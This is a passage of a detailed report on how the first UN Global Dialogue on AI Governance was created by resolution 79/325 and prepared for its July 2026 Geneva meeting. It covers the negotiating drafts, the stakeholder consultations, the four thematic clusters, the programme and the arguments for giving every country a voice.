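# Preparing the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Geneva, July 2026)

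## What the Dialogue is and how it was created

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting about how the world should govern artificial intelligence. It first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at the Palexpo convention centre in Geneva. The United Nations (2026) describes it as the place where all governments can discuss cooperation on AI with "stakeholders", the UN's word for companies, researchers, engineers, civil society groups and other participants who do not represent a state. Participants exchange views and experience, but the meeting cannot adopt rules.

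The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first Dialogue. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the first day opened with a ceremony and an hour on a new scientific report, followed by two hours for government speakers and one hour for a mixed panel of stakeholders. In the afternoon, participants split into parallel discussions by theme. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening ceremony that the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table", according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. His remark goes back to a count from 2024, where the Dialogue's history also begins.

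### From an expert report to the Global Digital Compact

On 26 October 2023 Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, all serving in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' page *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body's final report, which has the same title, came out on 19 September 2024. The report examined which countries belonged to seven prominent international AI initiatives. Of the UN's 193 member states, seven took part in all seven initiatives and 118 in none, most of the 118 in the Global South, according to the United Nations' press release *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

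The advisory body made seven recommendations. The first was an international scientific panel, and the second was a "policy dialogue" at the UN, in which governments would meet both among themselves and with stakeholders. The dialogue was meant to find common ground and make national rules interoperable, so they could work together without being identical. The other five were an exchange on technical standards, a network for training and computing power, a global AI fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

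On 22 September 2024, three days after the report, the United Nations member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. Governments had already had access to an interim version of the report, which the advisory body published the previous December. In the Compact, the states committed outright to only two of the seven recommendations, the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. They asked Guterres to work out voluntary financing options for the fund and called on standards organisations to cooperate.

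The Compact contains little detail about either body, but it does place the Dialogue "in the margins of existing relevant United Nations conferences and meetings", which ruled out a free-standing summit. The states asked the President of the General Assembly, the UN body in which every member has one vote, to appoint two co-facilitators to lead negotiations on the remaining details. They also scheduled a high-level review of the Compact for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Much of the later bargaining was about what the Dialogue should deliver to that review.

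### Eight months of negotiation

In November 2024 Philémon Yang, then President of the Assembly, appointed the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor José Gómez Hernández and Maritza Chan Valverde, to co-facilitate the consultations. They chaired the first one on 17 January 2025, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co facilitators in the consultations* (2025). A paper of possible elements followed on 28 February and a "zero draft" on 19 March. Delegations held five readings of the zero draft and three of its first revision. By 17 July the co-facilitators had issued four numbered revisions.

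Stakeholders saw little of the negotiations. Amaj Rahimi-Midani, an environmental scientist who works with several UN agencies, complained that the negotiators invited them only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time (Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*). The research institute IISD, by contrast, describes "extensive consultations with diverse stakeholders". The official timeline, the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), supports the complaint. It lists one consultation with stakeholders on 18 February and one information session on 2 April. Organisations could also make written submissions for three weeks in February.

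The co-facilitators tried to close the talks with the fourth revision. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called it the final draft and put it under a silence procedure, meaning that it would stand unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. At least one delegation presumably objected, because a fifth revision dated 1 August is attached to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025), and the text that the Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025 differs from the fourth revision on the most disputed point.

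### What resolution 79/325 provides

The adopted text is resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It has twelve paragraphs. The first three deal with the Scientific Panel. Paragraph 4 creates the Dialogue and gives it two general aims, to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030) and to close digital divides between and within countries. Under these aims it lists seven subjects:

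- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications, high-performance computing and the skills to use it;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the interoperability of different approaches to governing AI;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems;
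- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The list is broad enough to include almost any civilian question about AI. It does not rank the topics, so the Co-Chairs decide which take priority.

Paragraphs 5 and 6 set the format. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside another UN event. In 2026 that event was the AI for Good Global Summit, which ITU holds in Geneva. In 2027 it will be a forum in New York on science, technology and innovation. Each Dialogue has a plenary for all participants with a segment for senior government representatives, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions.

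Under paragraph 7, the President of the Assembly appoints two new Co-Chairs every year, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The Co-Chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. This summary is the only written outcome every Dialogue must have, and governments do not negotiate it.

Under paragraph 8, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must also hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. They must consider the earlier summaries and stakeholders' contributions, and the result goes to the review of the Compact. The paragraph does not define a common understanding, set its length or form, or set out what happens if governments cannot agree.

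Paragraphs 10 and 11 cover funding. The Secretary-General is to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", and the Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Just before the adoption, a Secretariat official estimated that some of the new activities would cost $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. The estimate is small for a world meeting and excludes most of the real cost, including participants' travel and living expenses. The official could not yet estimate the cost of several other activities, including the second Dialogue, and warned that the work would depend on the UN having enough cash.

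Vidisha Mishra of the Global Solutions Initiative, a Berlin think tank, and Nicole Manger of the German foreign office saw a danger in this arrangement. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2025), they wrote that the UN office with a central role in running both bodies had only a handful of secured posts and relied largely on donations. They wanted clear, public criteria for vetting donors so that technology companies could not buy political influence. Paragraph 11 partly addresses that concern by requiring donors to be visible, but the resolution contains no test that would exclude any of them.

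Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of both bodies during the Compact review. The resolution sets no expiry date for the Dialogue but does not guarantee it beyond 2027.

The Scientific Panel is the Dialogue's research counterpart. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess and bring together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one report a year, with shorter thematic briefs where they see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe what a policy would probably do but cannot recommend it. They present it at the Dialogue, which gives governments with very different expertise a common account of the facts before their discussions. The Panel's chairs also report to the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The Assembly appoints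 the members from a list that the Secretary-General draws up, and it named the first 40 on 12 February 2026, in a recorded vote that the United States had requested, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports.

The resolution deliberately leaves some things out. Its opening paragraph excludes military AI from the work of both bodies, so the Dialogue does not cover autonomous weapons. The resolution does not give participants the power to make decisions that bind states. It also does not require governments to negotiate a declaration, although the draft did for a few weeks in the summer of 2025.

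### What the drafts show about the bargaining

The second, third and fourth revisions, here called drafts 2, 3 and 4, are public, and the changes between them show which points were contested.

| Point | Draft 2 (4 June 2025) | Draft 3 (24 June) | Draft 4 (17 July) | Final text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Mention only in a reference to the Compact | Outside the resolution | Outside the resolution and the work of both bodies | As in draft 4 |
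| Subjects of the Dialogue | Six | Seven, with open source | Seven | Seven |
| Result of later talks | An AI chapter in the Compact review | A separate Assembly resolution | A declaration | Common understandings |
| Who leads those talks | Not specified | Two new co-facilitators | Co-facilitators of the Compact review | Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue |
| Limit on Panel seats | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
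| Weight for states' nominations to the Panel | "Due consideration" | "Due consideration" | No mention | "Due consideration" |

The co-facilitators tightened the wording on military AI twice. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* only recalled that the commitments in the Compact concern the non-military domain. The third draft stated that the resolution itself does not cover military uses, but a delegation could still have argued that the Panel was free to assess research on them. The fourth draft closed that gap by extending the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. At the adoption, Russia drew attention to this clause and said that other forums, such as the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, already deal with the main military questions.

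Developing countries gained most between drafts 2 and 3. In draft 2 the second subject of the Dialogue was just "capacity gaps". Draft 3 expanded this into a full clause about access to applications, computing power and skills, and added an item on open-source software and open models further down the list. The gain is smaller than it looks, because the longer clause repeats almost word for word what states had already promised in the Compact in 2024. Mishra and Manger found the new open-source item promising but incomplete, because without safeguards open tools can also make existing vulnerabilities worse.

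The hardest bargaining was over paragraph 8, which covers what the Dialogue should lead to and who should steer that process. Draft 2 provided only for a chapter on AI governance within the Compact review. Under draft 3, two specially appointed co-facilitators would have prepared a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance before the review. This proved contentious, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), an analysis by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Draft 4 replaced the resolution with a declaration, which governments would negotiate under the co-facilitators of the Compact review and which stakeholders could endorse afterwards. The final text drops the declaration and replaces "negotiations" with "consultations". CADE calls this the most significant change from draft 4.

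The change of leadership also matters, because the co-facilitators of the Compact review are responsible for a process among governments, while the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue will have just run a meeting that included companies, researchers and civil society. The final text requires the Co-Chairs to consider what those groups contributed. Stakeholders thus lost the chance to sign a declaration but will be heard somewhat earlier. Although the final wording is softer in some respects, its consultations are meant to get governments "to agree", a verb that was not in paragraph 8 in drafts 2, 3 or 4. The United States objected to it at the adoption.

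A less prominent dispute was over how to choose the Panel's members. The first revision, of 15 May, would have left the choice to a 20-member appointment committee. States would have nominated half the committee and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Under Draft 2, the Secretary-General would instead propose a list of Panel members for the General Assembly to approve. Draft 4 dropped both the limit of two experts per nationality and the mention of nominations by states. The final text restored both, which suggests that several governments were unwilling to leave the selection to the Secretary-General alone.

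### The adoption and the launch

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means that no delegation insisted on one. Straight afterwards, Argentina dissociated itself from the whole text, as it had from the Pact for the Future, and the United States dissociated itself from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals and to gender. Rahimi-Midani therefore overstated the agreement in writing that all 193 member states had reached consensus.

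Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, for which Kenya had negotiated. The group said it was pleased to join the consensus and had shown considerable flexibility, but that this should not be mistaken for "a willingness to compromise on our core priorities" (Group of 77, 2025), the first of which was capacity-building. It had also pressed for real participation in nominating the Panel, "a clear outcome for the dialogue", and continuity for both bodies under a strong intergovernmental framework. Iran, speaking for itself, was blunter and named four of the group's demands that had not been met: a plenary in which governments would engage with the Panel, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome of the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for participants from developing countries.

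Speaking for the European Union, Denmark said the process had been "tougher than expected" and the Union was "not entirely satisfied with the final text". The Union's priorities from the start had been the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to all stakeholders, so that exchanges could build on everyone's experience from year to year. Denmark did not mention a negotiated outcome. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the UN press office's summary of the meeting, omits the Union's reservation and makes the meeting appear more harmonious than the transcript does.

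The American delegate rejected the central element of paragraph 8, saying that common understandings based on consultations among governments were unnecessary and would not fit a Dialogue meant for open and frank discussion. The United Kingdom had narrower concerns. It regretted that states could not know the full cost, and it insisted that the nationality limit creates no "country slots" on the Panel. Russia wanted ITU to play the key role in technical standards for AI. China welcomed both new bodies and recalled that it had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the month before.

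These statements explain the odd form of paragraph 8. The Group of 77 wanted the Dialogue to produce something definite, and the United States did not want governments to agree on anything through it. The Group could accept "common understandings" as an outcome, and the United States could let the phrase pass with an objection on the record. The resolution leaves the disagreement to the 2027 Co-Chairs. Whether they can resolve it is discussed later in this report.

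A month after the adoption, on 25 September 2025, the new President of the Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, chaired an informal meeting to launch the Dialogue while heads of state and government were gathered in New York. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) quotes Guterres describing the Dialogue's purpose there as "creating a space where governments, industry and civil society can advance common solutions together". The Group of 77 (2025) called the meeting a "key milestone", and the European Union (2025), represented this time by Latvia's foreign minister, also used the word "milestone".

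The first working session was still more than nine months away, which Mishra and Manger called "an eternity in AI timelines". Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of ITU, later defended the pace in *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. She told delegates in Geneva that the internet began to reach homes and businesses in the early 1990s, and the UN held a world summit about it a decade later. With generative AI, the UN had needed about three years. This is a fair comparison of the time to a first meeting, but the resolution does not ask governments to agree on anything about AI until the second Dialogue, in 2027.

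## How the Geneva meeting was prepared from January to June 2026

Annalena Baerbock announced Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar as Co-Chairs on 31 October 2025, in the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs* (2025). They had a little over eight months to prepare the meeting. Resolution 79/325 had already set the length and main parts of the programme, but the Co-Chairs still had to decide how to group the resolution's seven subjects, who would lead the discussions and how people outside government could contribute. The United Nations' *FAQ* gives the preparation time as eight months, while other UN texts give six, presumably because the structured consultations began only in January 2026.

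### The first consultations

In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) warned the Co-Chairs against two days of scripted national statements. It recommended regional consultations, open written submissions, hybrid formats and explicit targets for balanced participation. The Co-Chairs adopted the first two recommendations, but governments still had many hours for speeches.

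On 5 February diplomats, UN officials, companies and civil society groups met in New York to discuss the year ahead. By then more than 40 countries, about a fifth of the UN's members, had joined early consultations, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Governments wanted the Dialogue to be practical, to serve development and to include stakeholders as a core part, and they did not want to choose between innovation and safety or between development and human rights. Participants also concluded that the agenda must be selective and phased, which fits poorly with this unwillingness to choose. In the end the Co-Chairs kept all seven subjects on the agenda for July.

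The Co-Chairs held a first consultation in New Delhi in February, during the India AI Impact Summit. On 28 February they circulated the roadmap of milestones and expected outputs that they had promised, according to the invitation text in the University of Strathclyde's *United Nations Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). A virtual meeting with stakeholders followed on 18 March. The same day, the Co-Chairs wrote to ask stakeholders for views on the themes and structure, according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

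Stakeholders thus had more opportunities to participate than during the 2025 negotiations, but many still wanted firmer arrangements. In April, more than 30 organisations sent the Co-Chairs procedural recommendations, according to Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co-Chairs* (2026).

Some regional work took place outside the UN. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that a session with the Co-Chairs followed closed workshops for experts from Europe, Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean. The experts wanted clarity about the scope of AI governance at the UN and saw room to cooperate on standards and data. They also argued that countries cannot effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build. That claim is debatable, since many governments regulate aircraft and medicines they do not make, but it helps explain why capacity-building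 has such a large place in a dialogue about governance.

### The written submissions

The largest part of the consultation was a call for written inputs, open to governments, organisations and individuals until 30 April. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened the call, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*.

The published answers of the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, reproduce the questionnaire. It had eleven substantive questions. In one of them, respondents could pick at most four of the resolution's seven subjects as their priorities for urgent action. The other ten allowed up to 300 words each. They covered:

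- what would make the first Dialogue a success;
- the reasons for the chosen priorities, and any issues missing from the list;
- how gaps in governance affected the respondent's country, region or sector;
- what the Dialogue could add to international cooperation, and which existing initiatives it should build on;
- how stakeholders should take part, whose voices were missing and which formats would work;
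- examples of good policy.

Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, a research group, praised this openness in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) and noted that the UN had not taken the value of its own meeting for granted. A weakness of the format was that organisations could easily use it to advertise. The OECD, for example, recommended its own definition of an AI system, its framework for reporting AI incidents and its database of more than 2,200 policy initiatives. These may well be useful to the Dialogue, but 300 words leave little space to explain why one framework is better than another.

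The UN counted 1,532 unique submissions, which suggests that the organisers removed duplicates from a higher raw total. The "more than 1,500" in ITU's press release and in UN notices is evidently the same count, rounded down. More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society was the largest group, according to Aneja and Gupta. An overall average therefore reflects civil society's priorities more than governments', and the two differed. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

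More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, called for the process to continue after July, which ITU presented as an area of consensus. Because none of the eleven questions was directly about continuity, the number is impressive, but the views of the other two thirds are unknown. The resolution had already provided for a second Dialogue in 2027. Some respondents may have wanted work between the yearly meetings, and others simply an assurance that the next one would take place.

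### From seven subjects to four clusters

The Co-Chairs presented their plan in April, in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*. They divided the resolution's seven subjects into four thematic clusters, each with its own session. The table lists the final titles, slightly shortened, and the people the Co-Chairs chose in June to lead the discussions.

| Thematic cluster | Subjects of the resolution | Leaders of the discussion |
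|---|---|---|
| 1. AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Mark-Alexandre Doumba, minister, Gabon; Rashid Khan, Yellow.ai |
| 2. Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open AI models | Dominic Alexander Smith, minister, Trinidad and Tobago; Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation |
| 3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; interoperability of governance approaches | Paula Bogantes Zamora, minister, Costa Rica; Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
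| 4. Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Óscar López Águeda, minister, Spain; Linda Bonyo, Lawyers Hub Africa |

In its *FAQ*, the UN describes the clusters as a practical way to organise the discussions, based on feedback from member states, and stresses that they do not reopen the seven subjects. The grouping put open-source models in the session on divides, where people mostly discuss them as a way for poorer countries to gain access. The risks of releasing powerful models openly would have fitted better in the third cluster. Safety had to share a session with interoperability, which can easily fill a day by itself.

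At a press briefing in Geneva in April, Tammsaar said that human rights were expected to feature in all the discussions but that stakeholders had also asked for a separate theme, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Without that request, human rights might not have had their own session.

The Co-Chairs told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's meeting that governments had received the draft well, and made only small changes to the titles. In the first cluster, "societal, cultural and economic dimensions" became the full list of six adjectives from the resolution. In the third, "responsible and interoperable approaches" became "interoperability and compatibility of approaches". Both changes brought the text closer to language that governments had already accepted, a common way for diplomats to avoid a new argument.

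The written submissions cannot have had much influence on the clusters. CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and an international digital rights coalition, pointed out in their joint response that the draft note came out after the questionnaire, although the portal was still open. The UN kept all four clusters and had settled their final titles by mid-May, two weeks after the submission deadline. The submissions could have shaped each session's subtopics and guiding questions, which the UN developed through further consultations. The order of events also makes the results harder to use, because respondents chose among seven subjects while the Geneva sessions covered four combinations of them.

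### The two-day programme

The final programme had twelve official sessions. The first two clusters met in parallel on the afternoon of 6 July, and the other two met on 7 July from 9 a.m. to noon. According to the programme published by eTrade for all, the rest of that day consisted of three 90-minute sessions: a discussion of other AI governance initiatives, more government speeches and a concluding exchange called the "Dialogue of Dialogues".

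The draft note proposed that the thematic discussions begin with short introductions by experts, followed by a moderated panel and then remarks from governments and stakeholders who had signed up in advance. These sessions were supposed to yield practical insights and possible priority actions for the Co-Chairs' summary, so they mattered more to the written result than the plenary speeches did.

The draft programme gave governments two slots for speeches, totalling two and a half hours. The final version gave them three, of which the first and third alone took three and a half hours. The Co-Chairs also extended the thematic discussions on the second day from two hours to three, but cut the concluding exchanges between governments and stakeholders from three hours, in two sessions, to 90 minutes. In February they had emphasised the need to avoid plenaries consisting only of speeches. They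 did avoid that, but governments' demand for speaking time evidently limited how far they could move away from speeches.

The final programme also improved on the draft by putting the Scientific Panel before the ministers, whom its report was supposed to inform. In the draft, the ministers would have spoken for an hour first. The title of the government segment changed from "Advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches" to "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches". The new title puts the benefits first and leaves out the word "governance".

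The UN said the limit of two parallel discussions was meant to help smaller delegations. A country with one delegate still had to choose between the discussions on opportunities and capacity-building on the first day, and between those on safety and human rights on the second.

### Choosing who would lead the discussions

On 13 May the Co-Chairs invited applications to lead the thematic discussions. One government and one stakeholder would lead each cluster. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* describes the role as helping to design the discussion and keep it balanced. Governments had to nominate a head of state or government, a minister or another high-level representative. The United Nations later moved the deadline to noon New York time on 28 May.

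The call brought in 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, many of whom must have applied for more than one cluster. After the joint secretariat had done a first analysis, the Co-Chairs chose eight people, weighing expertise, geography, gender and the variety of stakeholders. They announced the eight on 8 June in a letter published by the United Nations (2026), which calls them "co-leads" rather than "co-chairs", the term used in the May invitation. The co-leads were to open the sessions, help complete the session programmes, and record the main insights and ideas for follow-up. The last task gave them some influence over what went into the Co-Chairs' summary.

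Three of the four governments represent developing countries. None is a major AI power, and none is from Asia, despite Asia's large share of the written submissions. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations on the resolution the year before. The only company among the stakeholders was Yellow.ai, which sells conversational AI to businesses. No developer of frontier models had a leading role of its own, although large technology companies helped to found the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Kurbalija's DiploFoundation runs Digital Watch, so Digital Watch is not a complete outsider when it reports on the Dialogue.

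In May the UN also launched a Partnerships Hub, a web page where governments and stakeholders could voluntarily present their projects and commitments. It accepted entries for the first Dialogue until 23 June.

### The joint secretariat and ITU's summit

The joint secretariat consisted of ITU, UNESCO (the UN's education and culture agency), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the Executive Office of the Secretary-General. ITU and UNESCO coordinated it for the first session. The Co-Chairs remained responsible for the themes and the choice of co-leads.

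Guterres invited heads of state and government. ITU forwarded the invitation to its member states on 23 April in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026) and asked governments to signal their interest early. It also asked countries and organisations to contribute towards the cost of hosting the meeting, because of the resolution's limits on funding. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the UN system's focal point for digital cooperation, ran the call for written inputs. UNESCO brought its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all its member states had adopted, and ITU brought its work on technical standards.

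ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies also worked with the Digital Cooperation Fund to arrange travel support for participants from developing countries. This support depended on donors, and the UN names four: the ASEAN Foundation, the Slovak foreign ministry and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. None of them is a technology company, so Mishra and Manger's fear of corporate influence did not come true on this point.

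The resolution had placed the first Dialogue alongside AI for Good, which ITU has held every year since 2017. According to ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026), more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries, including ministers from 100 countries, attended the 2025 summit and the related events on the information society. With the two events together, a small government already sending a minister to Geneva could add the Dialogue at little extra cost. In a letter to stakeholders issued on 20 May, the Co-Chairs emphasised the chance to bring together everyone already working on AI governance and digital cooperation (United Nations, 2026).

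Holding the Dialogue in the same week as ITU's AI for Good summit had disadvantages. The summit began on 7 July, while the Dialogue was still in session. *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026), a briefing for parliaments from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, lists a summit panel on the role of parliaments at 11:30 that morning. At the same time, the Dialogue was discussing human oversight and accountability, the subject closest to parliaments' own work. The summit also had commercial sponsors, including Microsoft, and Google and TikTok were "networking partners". These companies were sponsoring the summit, not the Dialogue, but many visitors to Palexpo that week may not have noticed the difference.

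The meetings' names also cause confusion. On 10 July 2025 ITU had held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" as part of AI for Good. It was not the first such event. The co-chairs, Majed Al Mesmar, who heads the United Arab Emirates' telecommunications regulator, and Anne Bouverot, then France's special envoy for AI, summarised the discussions in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). According to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue*, ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, welcomed over 9,000 participants, compared with 1,500 a year earlier, and said that 76% came from developing countries. The 9,000 figure probably covers the whole summit.

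Both dialogues bring governments and stakeholders together and end with a summary by two chairs, but their mandates differ. ITU organised the 2025 event with 53 UN entities as part of its own summit, while the Global Dialogue answers to the General Assembly. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), ITU tried to connect the two by offering the 2025 summary, "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", as a possible input to the new Dialogue.

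### Registration

Registration for stakeholders was open by 20 May and closed on 25 June, after which the United Nations considered requests only in exceptional cases. The organisers reviewed every application. Individuals without an organisation could not attend, although the call for written inputs, which helped to inform the agenda, had accepted them.

The documents required for registration depended on the type of participant, according to the United Nations registration page. Governments sent a note verbale, a formal diplomatic message, naming their delegation. Companies, universities and non-governmental organisations needed a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of the organisation or of the relevant department. UN staff used their official pass. At first, everyone had to upload a copy of a passport or identity card. By 17 June, the rules in the United Nations'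 *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) required only the passport or identity card number. They also included a new category for local and regional governments, legislatures, courts and public agencies, whose representatives could register with a nomination letter.

Participants who wanted to speak at the meeting had to sign up separately. From 8 June governments could join the speakers' lists through e-deleGATE, the UN's portal for delegations, while stakeholders had a separate online form. AI for Good also required its own registration and, for the first time, charged a participation fee, though ITU member governments, UN agencies and civil society were exempt. Journalists could apply until 25 June for a single accreditation covering the Dialogue, AI for Good and the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, which ran all week.

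### What the UN and the press stressed in June

The main message in June was that every country should have a voice. ITU's media advisory of 2 June, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July* (2026), said the purpose was to make AI governance reflect the priorities of all nations, not only the most advanced ones. The advisory largely repeated the text of the Dialogue's website, but where the website says that AI's opportunities are real and "so are its risks", the advisory replaced "risks" with "challenges". The UN's notice of 15 June (United Nations, 2026) kept "risks", presented the Dialogue as a step from principles to practice, and drew attention to the number of written submissions.

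López and Tammsaar gave their own account in ITU's *July in Geneva brings critical global AI conversations*, a preview with a podcast interview. López said that many countries were lagging behind and "still don't know how to make good use of AI". The preview describes countries struggling to adjust to new social and economic realities, and lists possible benefits in health care, disease control, climate monitoring and financial inclusion. It discusses safety mostly in terms of human oversight. Tammsaar insisted that a human must have the last word, whatever the technical solution.

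Tammsaar also called the meeting a "Dialogue of the dialogues", arguing that governance talks were going on in many places and only the UN had the reach to bring them together. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, had used almost the same phrase at the April briefing, and the draft note already had a session with that name. The description addressed a concern from February, when diplomats and experts cautioned against duplicating existing forums. It is also modest, because a meeting that connects other talks does not need to produce rules of its own.

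The Inter-Parliamentary Union told parliaments on 18 June that the frameworks, standards and common understanding from the week's three events would set the terms for national AI laws. That exaggerated the role of the Dialogue, which cannot adopt rules. The trade press added little. *UN's AI for Good Summit Convenes in Geneva in July*, published by Compare the Cloud, put the summit first and closely followed ITU's description of the events.

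Severe risks from AI barely figured in these texts, but by 5 July the emphasis had shifted. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a reprint of a UN News preview, opens with the question of whether AI can benefit all of humanity without causing catastrophic harm. The Scientific Panel had released its preliminary report four days earlier, warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and this probably explains much of the change.

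## The case for a voice for every country and for international agreements

The UN's main message about the Dialogue is that every country should have a voice, and its argument is about legitimacy. A few countries build the most capable AI systems, and their governments and companies make most of the decisions about them, while people everywhere live with the results. Guterres told the opening session on 6 July that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He added that the longer governments wait, the harder it will be to spread this power more widely.

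Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian member of the Scientific Panel, made a more practical argument two weeks before the meeting. He said that differing national laws slow innovation and widen the gap between countries, so governments need agreements that protect countries that do not develop AI. The two arguments support each other, because if the world needs common rules, it matters a great deal who writes them.

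### The legitimacy argument

Guterres had already argued in February, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, that a small group of states must not decide the future of AI on their own, and neither should "a few billionaires", according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The UN's press release on the 2024 advisory report described AI development as "in the hands of a few multinational companies in a few countries" and warned that most people could face the effects without any say in the decisions, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*.

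People who write rules in one country often do not know what another country needs, and have little reason to find out. Two speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, reported in Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026), show what they might miss. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others decide about AI. A country that hosts data centres has to find water, energy and land for them, and safety rules for model developers would probably not cover these demands. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, feared that poor governance would leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". He did not think national laws would solve this, because the technology crosses every border.

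The Co-Chairs were more cautious than Guterres and presented the Dialogue mainly as a link between existing talks. At the April press briefing, Gill said that countries differ widely in their capacity to govern AI as well as to use it, Digital Watch reports. India's minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said in Geneva that developing countries need more support to take a meaningful part in shaping global rules, and that the UN is the right place to build consensus, according to *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026).

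Few people dispute that most countries have little say in AI governance. *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, found that the United States, Europe and China dominate both the creation of AI and policymaking, with virtually everyone else behind. ITU wrote in its 2025 governance report that more than 100 countries have no meaningful voice. It also credited India and the African Union with actively shaping the outcome of that year's Paris AI summit, so developing countries can have influence outside the UN if they are large or act together.

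### Who belongs to which forum

The G7, with seven member countries, and the OECD, with 38, have both written rules for AI that reach well beyond their members. The G20, which includes Brazil, India and Indonesia, endorsed principles similar to the OECD's in 2019, and in 2023 the G7's Hiroshima process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* recounts.

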